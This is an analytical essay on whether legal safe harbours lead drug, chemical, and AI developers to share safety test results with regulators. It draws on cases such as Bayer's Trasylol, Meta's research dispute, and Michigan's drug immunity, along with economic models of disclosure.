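# Liability safe harbours and the sharing of safety test data with regulators

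## What is a liability safe harbour, and how could it change what a firm tells a regulator?

A liability safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from some legal consequences if it meets a stated condition, such as getting a regulator's approval for the product, complying with a technical standard, or handing over safety test results. Safe harbours exist in the law on medicines, aviation, chemicals and financial markets, and legislators proposed new ones for AI in 2025 and 2026. One of the main arguments for them is that removing part of the legal threat might make firms more forthcoming with regulators. The firm that makes and tests a product normally knows more about its dangers than any regulator does, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects lawsuits over what it knows.

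The heart surgery drug Trasylol illustrates what such a rule would have to change. Surgeons used it to reduce bleeding. In January 2006 the FDA, the US regulator of medicines, began a safety review after two published studies linked the drug to kidney damage and other complications. The agency's outside advisers met in public on 21 September. *FDA Advisory Committee Strongly Endorses Use of Trasylol® in CABG Surgery Patients* (2006), a press release from the manufacturer, Bayer, reports that 18 of them voted that the data supported acceptable safety in coronary bypass patients, and one abstained. The FDA did not know that Bayer had another study. A contractor had examined the hospital records of 67,000 bypass patients, 30,000 of whom had received Trasylol, and had preliminarily found that the drug might raise the risk of death, kidney failure, heart failure and stroke.

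Bayer told the FDA about the study on 27 September, the same day the agency received a tip about it, according to Patient Care. Two days later the FDA made the finding public and advised doctors to consider limiting the drug's use. It also cautioned that doctors had chosen which patients received Trasylol, so those patients may already have been sicker. Bayer called its silence "a mistake" and explained that the data were preliminary and raised questions about method. In 2007 it took the drug off the market after a Canadian study pointed to higher death rates. Three years later about 2,000 lawsuits were pending, and Bayer had agreed to settle some 200 of them for an estimated average of $400,000 to $510,000, a total of roughly $80 million to $100 million, according to CPHI Online's *Bayer resolves 200 Trasylol lawsuits* (2010). Without admitting wrongdoing, Bayer later settled government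 claims that it had, among other things, played down the risks of Trasylol and two other drugs (Insurance Journal, 2022).

A developer with a worrying result can foresee most of this. If it discloses the result, the regulator may restrict the product, the press will report the finding, and lawyers for injured people will gain a document that connects the product to the injury. If it says nothing, sales continue, the regulator decides on incomplete evidence, and some of the injured may never learn the cause. Staying silent is also risky for the developer, because a study that surfaces later shows that it knew. The Bayer episode illustrates this choice but does not prove that fear of lawsuits decided it, since Bayer gave a scientific reason for withholding its data.

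### The liability at stake

Tort liability is the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed, and private lawsuits enforce it. Most claims rest on negligence, where the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused a legally recognised harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took all due care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the examples of keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Product liability, which covers defective goods, combines negligence and strict liability in a mix that varies by US state. Courts can add punitive damages to compensation to punish especially bad conduct, such as going ahead despite a known and serious danger.

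Two features of US law, discovery and preemption, matter for test data in particular. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, so an internal study can reach a jury whether or not a regulator has seen it. Preemption is the doctrine by which federal law displaces state law. Because tort law is mostly state law, a federal statute can eliminate a damages claim altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of Drug and Medical Device Claims* (2013) describes this effect as immunising the manufacturer.

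Liability often makes firms more careful, but it can also discourage them from finding out whether their products cause harm. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, described this problem for chemicals that cause disease after long delays. A plaintiff needs scientific research connecting the substance to the illness before a case can begin, and the manufacturer is best placed to do that research. A manufacturer can generally avoid liability by doing none, because nobody else is likely to do it. If it tests voluntarily, it may produce the evidence that makes it liable, and courts do not reliably protect firms even when their testing is exemplary. Wagner reported that more than 80 per cent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research, and attributed this partly to liability rules and partly to failures of markets and regulators. The argument is weaker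 for injuries that appear at once, or for rare diseases with a single known cause, because plaintiffs can prove causation without the manufacturer's help. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argued that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, extends the point to AI developers, with some qualifications. A thorough testing record can help a developer prove reasonable care in court, but it can also help the plaintiff prove causation and show that the developer knew of the risk, which opens the way to punitive damages. Moving from negligence to strict liability would not solve the problem. Juries would still punish knowing misconduct, and evidence of causation would become more dangerous to hold because a plaintiff would no longer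 have to prove carelessness as well. Ramakrishnan also attributes much of the reluctance to ordinary market pressure, because bad test results damage reputations even where nobody sues. A rule that removes only liability would not relieve that pressure.

Ramakrishnan argues that the stakes are unusually high for AI because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies and so little regulation requires them to look for dangers. But a safe harbour is only as valuable as the liability it removes, and how much liability AI developers face is uncertain. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product under product liability law. The law may also become stricter. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported a bill from the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

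### Four kinds of safe harbour

Safe harbours differ in which legal consequence they remove. The most far-reaching remove the damages claim itself. Under a compliance defence, a product that a regulator has approved, or that meets the regulator's standards, cannot be the basis of a claim, or courts must presume it sound. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts ordinarily treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability, so a legislature has to create the defence deliberately. Outright immunity and preemption can produce the same result. The regulator gets information through the approval process, in which the developer must submit its test results. After approval, the developer has less reason to share information and may not report bad results that arrive later. Some statutes therefore add a withholding exception, which removes the protection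 from a developer that hid or misstated information.

A reporting privilege is narrower. It lets people sue but prevents them from obtaining a safety report or using it as evidence. If such a privilege had covered what Bayer sent the FDA, patients could still have brought their cases based on the published studies. The privilege's effect would have depended on its wording, especially on whether it covered only the submission to the agency or also the hospital data and the contractor's analysis in Bayer's files.

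A self-reporting discount cuts the fine for a firm that reports its own violation before the authorities find it, but does not affect damages in private lawsuits. It also applies only to violations, and a worrying test result usually is not one. The discount is therefore of little use to a developer unless some other law already required the developer to run the test or report the finding.

The remaining kind of safe harbour protects a firm from liability for predictions that prove wrong. It matters for AI because regulators want to know about models that do not exist yet, so they ask developers for capability forecasts, which estimate what a product will be able to do and what risks will follow. Even an honest forecast can be badly wrong, and a developer that could be sued over every error will forecast as little as it can or hedge until the forecast is useless.

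In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed safe harbours for AI developers that report safety information to government, and suggested environmental and financial regulation as models. The self-reporting discount is best known from environmental regulation, and the protection for forecasts from financial regulation. Neither measure would necessarily stop an injured person from using a developer's test results in a damages suit.

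### Telling the regulator and telling the public

A safe harbour is different from confidentiality, though people often confuse the two. A confidentiality rule stops a regulator from publishing a document or passing it to competitors, but the developer remains liable for any harm the product causes, and a plaintiff may still demand the developer's own copy in discovery. A reporting privilege is the safe harbour closest to confidentiality, because it can keep a safety report from people who sue, but it does not by itself stop a regulator from publishing the report. Other safe harbours may spare the developer damages or a fine even if the report is public.

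The distinction matters because disclosure to a regulator and disclosure to the public have different drawbacks, and Kolt and colleagues build their proposal around it. Only government would receive details of how a company trains its models. Safety evaluations and incident reports would also go to other developers and independent experts, possibly with the company's name removed, although Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess the name from the evaluations. Government would see the name in either case.

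What a firm tells a regulator can quickly become public. The FDA issued a public notice two days after Bayer's disclosure, and any developer watching would have concluded that telling the agency meant telling everyone. Strict secrecy would have reassured Bayer, but it would have been worse for patients, since surgeons could limit their use of the drug only once they had heard about the study. If Ramakrishnan is right about market pressure, a developer may want confidentiality as well as a safe harbour before it volunteers anything damaging, and a regulator that grants both gives up a lot.

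### Running the test, writing it down, passing it on

Before a firm can disclose a test result, somebody must decide to run the test and record the result in a form that others can use. The law can encourage one of these decisions while discouraging another. Bayer had run its study and had the findings in writing but failed to pass them on in time, whereas the chemical manufacturers in Wagner's account never ran the test.

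The middle step, writing things down, gets less attention. A rare example comes from a 2023 lawsuit that the District of Columbia brought under its consumer protection law against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In discovery, Meta handed over messages between its researchers, then tried to take some of them back as confidential legal communications. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to remove passages showing that the company knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Other messages discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in pending lawsuits. The judge ruled that Meta could not keep the messages secret.

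The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice in order to obscure its liability, but expressly did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Business groups argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that lawyers routinely advise companies on reducing litigation risk. A federal judge in California declined to apply the same exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July 2026 the District's appeals court let the original order stand, finding no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The dispute was over legal secrecy, however,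 and Meta did not challenge the accuracy of the messages, so they remain good evidence that liability can shape what a company studies and writes down.

A developer can also avoid creating records by choosing how it releases a product. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, or to keep the model on its own servers and sell access. The company can log what users do on its servers but not what they do with published weights, so if it publishes them, the victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Because victims must prove causation, the company has a reason to choose the riskier form of release.

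A rule aimed at one step can therefore interfere with another. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A reporting privilege that covers only the regulator's copy makes it safer for a firm to share a result, but not to produce one. A shield against damages reduces the legal risk of testing, recording and reporting, but it also reduces what a firm would have to pay for causing harm.

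### What would count as evidence

The number of reports is the easiest measure of whether safe harbours make developers of drugs, vehicles, chemicals, aircraft and AI systems tell regulators more about what their tests and forecasts show. Researchers can compare the number before and after a rule takes effect, or between firms with and without its protection. A higher number alone is weak evidence, because firms may report trivia to gain the protection or report what they would have reported anyway.

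Reports would matter more if they revealed serious dangers that the regulator did not know about and that could change a decision. Bayer's study would have been such a report if the company had delivered it before the advisers voted. Safer products would matter most, but they are the hardest result to attribute to a safe harbour. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort liability can push firms to be safer than regulation requires, so a rule that removes it may weaken precautions even as it improves reporting. The regulator could then be better informed about products that are no safer than before, or are more dangerous.

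## When does theory say a safe harbour will bring out test results?

A developer with a worrying test result can compare the expected cost of staying silent with the expected cost of disclosing it. Economists calculate an expected cost by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. A small model based on these costs is crude, but it shows which safe harbours could change the developer's decision.

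Let L be the damages the developer must pay if it is held liable. The chance that it ends up paying them is p if the result stays inside the company and q if it discloses. Usually q is larger than p, because disclosure gives plaintiffs evidence. R is the cost of the regulator's response, such as lost sales after a warning, and s is the share of liability that the safe harbour removes from a developer that discloses. Silence then has an expected cost of pL. Disclosure costs the liability that remains, (1 − s)qL, plus R. The developer discloses when

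(1 − s)qL + R < pL

Suppose that L is $500 million, p is 0.1, q is 0.4 and R is $20 million. Staying silent costs the developer $50 million in expected damages. Disclosing without protection costs $220 million, of which $200 million is expected damages and $20 million is for the regulator's response, so the developer stays silent. A safe harbour that removes 90 per cent of the liability from disclosure cuts its cost to $40 million, which makes it cheaper than silence.

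Removing 80 per cent of the damages would not have led this developer to disclose, because disclosure would still have cost it $60 million. The share removed has to exceed 1 − (pL − R)/(qL), which is 85 per cent in the example. A cautious legislature that removes only half may therefore get no results from this developer, while reducing the damages owed by others that would have disclosed anyway.

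| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $50m | $220m | Silence |
| Disclosure removes 80% of liability | $50m | $60m | Silence |
| Disclosure removes 90% of liability | $50m | $40m | Disclosure |
| Disclosure removes all liability | $50m | $20m | Disclosure |
| Immunity with or without disclosure | $0 | $20m | Silence |
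| Disclosure removes all liability, but p is only 0.03 | $15m | $20m | Silence |

Immunity that applies whether or not the developer discloses is the most generous protection in the table, but it fails to bring out test results. Under a safe harbour, a developer discloses to avoid the liability it would face if it stayed silent. Unconditional immunity removes that liability, while disclosure still brings the regulator's response.

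Even full immunity for developers that disclose can fail to bring out test results. With s at 100 per cent, the condition becomes R < pL, so the developer discloses only if the regulator's response would cost it less than the lawsuits it expects if it stays silent. If p falls to 0.03, the expected cost of lawsuits is $15 million and the regulator's response still costs $20 million, so the developer stays silent. p is often low when harm is spread thinly over many people, because few of them sue. A harsh regulator can also deter disclosure. If R were $60 million, even full immunity would not bring out the result in the original example. For a drug like Trasylol, R could include most of the product's future sales.

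The model treats L as fixed, but an early warning may prevent some of the injuries, which favours disclosure. If disclosure halved the damages, the cost of disclosing without protection would fall from $220 million to $120 million, and the safe harbour would need to remove only a little over 70 per cent of the liability. A safe harbour should therefore draw out a test result more easily if the result arrives before the product is in wide use than if it arrives after most of the harm has happened.

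### Adding a penalty for concealment

Lawmakers can also make silence more expensive. If F is the penalty for concealment and d is the chance that the authorities discover it, the developer discloses when

(1 − s)qL + R < pL + dF

Without a safe harbour, the expected penalty dF in the example would have to exceed $170 million. If the authorities discover one concealment in ten, the penalty itself would have to exceed $1.7 billion. Actual penalties have been far smaller. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, reports that General Motors paid $35 million, then the legal maximum for a related series of violations, for failing to tell the US vehicle safety regulator about defective ignition switches that had caused thirteen documented deaths. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a fine of that size adds $3.5 million to the expected cost of concealment.

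A safe harbour and a penalty can each make up for weakness in the other. If the safe harbour removes half the liability, the penalty needed to make the developer disclose falls from $1.7 billion to $700 million. If the developer has immunity whether or not it discloses, a penalty above $200 million is enough, because disclosure exposes it only to the regulator's response. Unconditional immunity is useless by itself, but it makes a duty to disclose much easier to enforce. The drawback is that liability no longer gives the developer any reason to make the product safer.

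A withholding exception also penalises concealment, but the penalty is the loss of immunity. The expected cost of staying silent is L multiplied by the probability that the concealment is discovered and plaintiffs then win. If that probability is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $50 million and the developer should disclose. At 3 per cent, it is $15 million and the exception doesn't change the developer's decision, even though the statute looks strict.

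### How much protection is too much

In the calculation so far, a larger s always makes disclosure more attractive, which favours a generous safe harbour. Work on self-reporting explains why a legislature might still limit it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) took a standard model in which the authorities catch only some of those who cause harm, and added the option for offenders to report themselves. They found that self-reporting saves the authorities money, because they need not detect people who come forward, and reduces the risk those people bear by replacing an uncertain sanction with a certain one.

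The payment under a safe harbour should be set slightly below the expected fine. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of a $500 million fine should be willing to make a guaranteed payment of slightly less than $50 million instead. The expected cost of the offence hardly changes, so people are deterred almost as much as before. US environmental regulators have applied this principle to unreported studies of chemicals.

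By this standard, the ideal safe harbour in the example would remove just over 85 per cent of the liability, leaving the developer with a total cost slightly below the $50 million it faces if it stays silent. Removing 90 per cent would make causing the harm $10 million cheaper, and full immunity would make it $30 million cheaper. A legislature cannot set the figure this precisely, however, because the developer knows more about its own p and q. A second developer might have a 30 per cent chance of paying if it stays silent, so that silence costs it $150 million. It would disclose if the safe harbour removed a little over 35 per cent of its liability. A uniform 90 per cent reduction would cut its costs to $40 million, a windfall of $110 million.

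Injured people bear much of the cost of a generous safe harbour. In the original example, they can expect to collect $50 million if the developer stays silent and $20 million if it discloses under the 90 per cent safe harbour. The regulator's response costs the developer money, but none of it goes to injured people. They are better off only if the disclosure prevents enough injuries.

Tort law also fits the Kaplow and Shavell model imperfectly. An enforcement agency can set the exact payment in advance, but a developer that keeps even a tenth of its liability must still wait for juries to decide what it owes, so it loses much of the benefit of certainty.

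Whether the public should give up liability in exchange for information depends on what liability and regulation each do well. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared them on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay in full, whether it would be sued, and what the system costs to run. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which is an advantage when the developer understands the danger better than the regulator. It works poorly if the developer expects not to be sued or couldn't pay in full. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of liability is diluted.

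A safe harbour weakens liability to address the main defect of regulation, which is that the regulator does not know enough. The public loses least from this where liability was already weak, but a safe harbour is also least effective there. A start-up with assets of $100 million, for instance, can lose no more than that, whatever damages a court awards. In the example, its expected cost of staying silent is therefore at most $10 million. That is less than the cost of the regulator's response, so even complete immunity gives the start-up no reason to disclose its test results.

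### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

All of this assumes that a test result exists. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines the earlier decision whether to test. In its model, each firm makes a different product and does not know how much harm it will cause. The firm can pay for a test to find out, at a price that varies between firms. Consumers know the general range of risks but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested.

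If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested. Firms with bad results can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for firms that never tested. Compulsory disclosure removes that option, which makes testing less valuable to firms.

An invented example that fits the paper's formula for linear demand shows how large the effect can be. A product is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. The firm earns $100 million if consumers know it is harmless, $25 million if they know it is dangerous, and about $56 million if nobody knows. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $62.5 million on average, so the test is worth only about $6 million to it. If firms may instead hide bad results, and a third of them test, consumers suspect every silent firm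 and its profit falls to $49 million. Testing then gives a firm an even chance of showing that its product is harmless and earning $100 million, so the test is worth more than $25 million. A firm would therefore run a test costing $15 million only if it could hide a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but voluntary disclosure gives them more reason to acquire it. They found no simple condition that determines which is better. In an earlier model, Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had concluded that freedom to keep silent led to too much investigation and that requiring sellers to disclose was desirable. The two models differ on whether extra testing is wasteful. In the later one, firms will usually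 test too little under compulsory disclosure because consumers receive part of the benefit. With linear demand, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

The case for voluntary disclosure is weaker than this even balance suggests if the regulator is looking for dangers. The extra tests help consumers by revealing more good results, but the bad ones stay hidden. The model also has no regulator who might act on a bad result. A conditional safe harbour tries to encourage developers to disclose bad results without discouraging them from testing. A developer may still keep silent, so testing is no less attractive than before, but disclosing a bad result now exposes it to less liability.

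Direct testing requirements would avoid the dilemma. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also compel disclosure, but they object that regulators know too little to specify the right tests. For example, federal rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require tests of how long brake cables last.

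### The advantage of not knowing

A safe harbour strong enough to make developers disclose existing test results may be far too weak to persuade them to test in the first place. The disclosure model can include the decision to test by adding u, the chance that a developer pays damages for a dangerous product it never tested. If u is 0.02 and the product turns out to be dangerous, a developer that didn't test it has an expected cost of $10 million. A developer that did test it would face $50 million if it stayed silent, $40 million if it disclosed under the 90 per cent safe harbour, and $20 million if it disclosed with full immunity. Not testing is the cheapest option, even before counting the price of the test.

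The comparison overstates the case for ignorance in some respects. A developer that expects a clean result may test to win approval or customers, and one that finds a danger may be able to remove it cheaply. Still, a low u matches Wagner's 1997 description of chemical makers' immunity for ignorance.

Regulation could add to the problem. Wagner observed that a manufacturer that reported worrying research was likely to receive a demand for more tests or face long proceedings over restrictions on its product, while one that had done no research would probably escape attention. In the model, only the first manufacturer incurs R. US law required companies to submit any safety tests they had when they notified the government of a new chemical, but a congressional research office found in 1983 that only about 17 per cent of the notices contained information on long-term effects.

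Wagner also cited a 1984 comparison by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The council judged that enough was known to assess the health hazards, at least partially, of 92 per cent of drugs and 94 per cent of pesticides, but only about 10 per cent of unregulated chemicals in commerce. The makers of all these products could be sued, so the gap suggests that testing requirements led to more research than liability did. However, drugs and pesticides differ from industrial chemicals in other ways, including how obvious the need for testing is. Wagner acknowledged that nobody seemed to have measured how liability rules affect safety testing for delayed harms.

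Developers can also influence the probabilities. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and spend money to discredit public research that points to harm. If the spending works, it lowers both p and u, which makes a safe harbour that depends on the developer's fear of being found out somewhat less effective.

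### Do juries punish companies for studying risk?

In the model so far, a test result affects only the chance of paying damages. It may also increase the amount, if jurors punish a company more severely for having studied a danger. The best-known example is a 1973 analysis of deaths in vehicle fires that an engineer prepared for General Motors. The engineer valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In a later lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, the plaintiffs said that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

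We cannot tell from the case whether the jury objected to GM doing the analysis at all or to its contents. As Viscusi points out, GM used far too low a value for a life. At the $7 million per life economists were using around the time of the trial, the benefits of moving the tank would have greatly exceeded the cost.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tried to separate the two explanations with an experiment on 489 people eligible for jury service. Each participant read one version of a case about a fatal defect in a vehicle's electrical system. In the main versions, the manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $4 million per life, but had decided against it. Participants learned that courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had corrected its later designs. They then decided whether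 to award punitive damages, and how much.

When the company had done no analysis but believed the risk was small, 85 per cent of participants favoured punitive damages, and the median award was $1 million. When it had compared costs and benefits, valuing each life at $800,000, about as many wanted to punish it, but the median rose to $3.5 million. When it instead valued each life at $3 million, the figure the vehicle safety regulator used at the time, the share favouring punishment did not fall, and the median rose to $10 million. Viscusi suggested that the company's figure served as an anchor, which jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously.

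In a follow-up experiment with 206 people, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, Viscusi (2002) tested whether a company could defend its analysis. In one version, the company had ignored an engineer's study, and 89 per cent of participants favoured punitive damages, with a median of $3 million. In the other, the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen doors and improve stability, and that it had chosen changes that might save more lives for less money. Support for punitive damages fell to 76 per cent and the median returned to $1 million. A good explanation removed most of the disadvantage of having done an analysis, but left the company little better off than one that had never done one.

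In *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, MacCoun replied to Viscusi's first experiment. He accepted the finding for the sake of argument but doubted that hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, could explain it. Every participant knew that the accident had happened, whether or not the company in their version had analysed the risk. MacCoun suggested that jurors and risk analysts may hold different views about blame. If jurors understand a company's analysis and disapprove of it, a safe harbour that keeps it from them overrides their moral judgement rather than correcting a mistake. MacCoun also cautioned that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials, where lawyers argue and jurors deliberate.

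Viscusi's study is also limited as evidence about test data. Its participants read about companies that had weighed lives against money and left a known danger in place. None read about a company that ran a test, found a problem and promptly told the regulator, and a jury might view such a company quite differently.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. The closest later work is Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), which reports five experiments with 1,046 participants. Under the Hand formula, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Jaeger varied those three quantities, but not whether the company had carried out an analysis. Participants took some account of whether the precaution was worth its cost, but they also judged defendants more harshly as the probability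 of harm increased, even when the precaution was not worth taking. They still did so when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. A test result showing a high probability of harm could therefore hurt a developer in court even if the developer's decision was economically sound.

Viscusi believes that car makers learned to avoid risk analyses for fear of juries. GM's own 315-page investigation of the ignition switch mentioned no safety studies, and the company had told staff to avoid the word "defect". But he is inferring a motive from missing records, and a company may neglect safety for other reasons. His remedy is a safe harbour for risk analyses that follow federal methods and use the government's value for a life. A company could introduce such an analysis in its defence, but plaintiffs could not use it separately. The company would lose this protection if the analysis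 showed that a safety feature was worthwhile and the company still left it out. This exception gives the company a reason to act on what it learns, which a blanket privilege would not do.

### The case that liability produces information

Other scholars expect liability to encourage testing. A developer that could have tested its product and did not may be negligent, in which case ignorance is no defence. In the model, this raises u, the chance of paying damages for an untested dangerous product. If u rises from 2 to 12 per cent, not testing costs the developer $60 million, while testing and disclosing under the 90 per cent safe harbour costs $40 million plus the price of the test. The developer then has a reason to both test and report. The safe harbour works here because untested products remain fully exposed to lawsuits. A broader immunity that also covered them would remove that incentive.

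Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of strict liability gives the counter-view some support. If a firm must compensate everyone its product injures, consumers need not consider the risk when deciding whether to buy, and the firm loses no sales by revealing it. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. The firm still benefits from testing, because knowing what injuries will cost helps it set a better price. If consumers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with meals, the firm has a motive to publish bad results, since it pays for the injuries that a warning would prevent. Under negligence, firms in the model escape liability by taking proper care in making the product, so they have the same reason to hide bad results as they would if liability did not exist.

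Wagner objects that such arguments assume injured people can prove their case. A firm has good reason to learn about injuries if it pays for all of them, but it pays for almost none when victims cannot identify the cause. Treating failure to test as negligence does not fully solve this, because the plaintiff must still prove causation without the missing test. Wagner later proposed that liability rules require companies to investigate widespread harms they have deliberately left unexamined. The proposal builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use tort law to produce the missing research.

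Which side is right depends largely on whether outsiders can discover the harm. Outsiders were already studying Trasylol, so Bayer would have gained little protection by not commissioning a study. But if an obscure industrial chemical causes a common cancer that appears decades later, its maker could reasonably expect that nobody else would study it.

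## Did liability shields make drug, vaccine and device makers tell regulators more?

Drug makers have less room than chemical makers to profit from ignorance, because US law requires them to test. A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug, and its application must include animal studies, clinical trials and any other relevant safety information it has received from any source. After approval, the company must investigate and report adverse events (injuries and illnesses in people taking the drug) and periodically send the FDA new information that might change the agency's conclusions. *Warner-Lambert Co., LLC v. Kent*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief in a Supreme Court case about the diabetes drug Rezulin, lists the penalties for breaking these rules. The FDA can withdraw approval, seize a misbranded drug, seek an injunction or pursue a criminal prosecution.

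On paper, a liability shield could add little to what the FDA receives, because the agency is already entitled to almost everything. In practice, it sees what the company sends and seldom has the means to look for the rest. Cave (2002), in *A Unified System for Ensuring Drug Safety*, a student paper at Harvard, noted that the FDA does not search manufacturers' records and relies on noticing inconsistencies in the data it receives. Plaintiffs' lawyers can afford to search because they earn a share of the damages. Two law firms suing over the diet drug combination fen-phen went through millions of documents from the manufacturer's warehouse. Tobias (2008), in *FDA Regulatory Compliance Reconsidered*, wrote that the agency may approve a drug before it has thorough data, partly because it depends so heavily on the manufacturer and is under pressure to decide quickly.

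The reporting rules also leave companies to judge, for example, whether a preliminary finding might change the FDA's view or whether a death in a trial was related to the drug. Bayer cited a judgement of this kind to explain why it held back its Trasylol study. A safe harbour could influence such judgements even where the law already requires disclosure.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

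In 1995 Michigan gave drug makers the strongest statutory protection in the country. A manufacturer was not liable for injuries caused by a drug if the FDA had approved it and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the manufacturer's control. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024), supporters argued that liability discouraged research, held back newer and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. The document does not list an argument that the protection would make manufacturers more candid with the FDA.

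Schuck (2008), in *FDA Preemption of State Tort Law in Drug Regulation*, found that only Michigan made compliance a complete defence. In several other states, including Colorado, Kansas and Texas, compliance created a presumption in the company's favour that a plaintiff could rebut. In Arizona, Ohio and Oregon, it only blocked punitive damages.

*State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (Troy, 2006) made the best case for Michigan's approach. Troy, a former chief counsel of the FDA who had gone on to represent drug companies, argued that the agency weighs the harm a drug will do against the harm of going without it, rather than setting a minimum standard that companies ought to exceed, as a regulator of lawnmowers might. On this view, a jury that makes the company pay for a known side effect is overruling a decision the agency has already made.

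That defence works only if the agency had the facts, so the statute had a withholding exception. A company lost its immunity if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that federal law required it to submit, and if the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it known. A company also lost its immunity if it bribed an FDA official.

The condition about approval was hard to meet. When the FDA learns of a new danger, it often changes the label and leaves the drug on sale. According to a 2006 opinion by Judge Guido Calabresi, the FDA authorised changes to Rezulin's label four times between November 1997 and June 1999 as evidence of liver damage emerged, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug only in March 2000. A Michigan company that hid a finding serious enough for a new warning, but not serious enough to end sales, would have kept its immunity even if courts had enforced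 the exception exactly as written.

### How the courts disabled the exception

Many courts did not enforce it, because of a case about bone screws. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for use in the spine. The manufacturer and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into components, renamed them and obtained clearance for use in arm and leg bones. Patients who had received the screws in their spines sued, claiming that the FDA would not have cleared them if the two companies had been honest about their purpose. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempted these "fraud-on-the-FDA" claims, because the FDA had its own powers to punish fraud and needed freedom to decide when to use them. The justices also worried that companies afraid of state juries would send the agency "a deluge of information that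 the Agency neither wants nor needs".

That worry is relevant to the value of safe harbours. The Court assumed that liability for withholding information would make companies disclose more, and objected that much of the extra material would be useless, but nobody had measured either effect.

Michigan's statute made fraud on the FDA only an exception to an immunity, and Buckman had not involved a statute of that kind. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, considered the Michigan statute in 2004. Julia Garcia had needed a liver transplant after taking Duract, an approved painkiller that its maker later withdrew. She had no evidence of fraud, but argued that the whole immunity should fall because Buckman had made its exception unusable. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (FindLaw), the court agreed with her about the exception, holding that plaintiffs could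 invoke fraud or bribery only if the federal government itself had found it, but it upheld the immunity. The judges thought Michigan's legislature would have preferred immunity on those terms to no immunity.

The immunity later protected Genentech, which sold the psoriasis drug Raptiva from 2003 until 2009 and withdrew it after reports of harm that included a rare brain infection. Patients and families sued, alleging that the company had failed to send the FDA the updated safety reports it had promised in its application. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims in *David Tiefenthal v. Genentech Inc* (Moore, 2012). The immunity required the drug and its label to comply with the FDA's approval, and a missing report did not obviously make either of them non-compliant. Even if it did, a court would have to judge whether the company's reports were adequate, a judgment that Buckman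 reserved for the agency. The lawsuits ended before anyone established whether Genentech had withheld anything.

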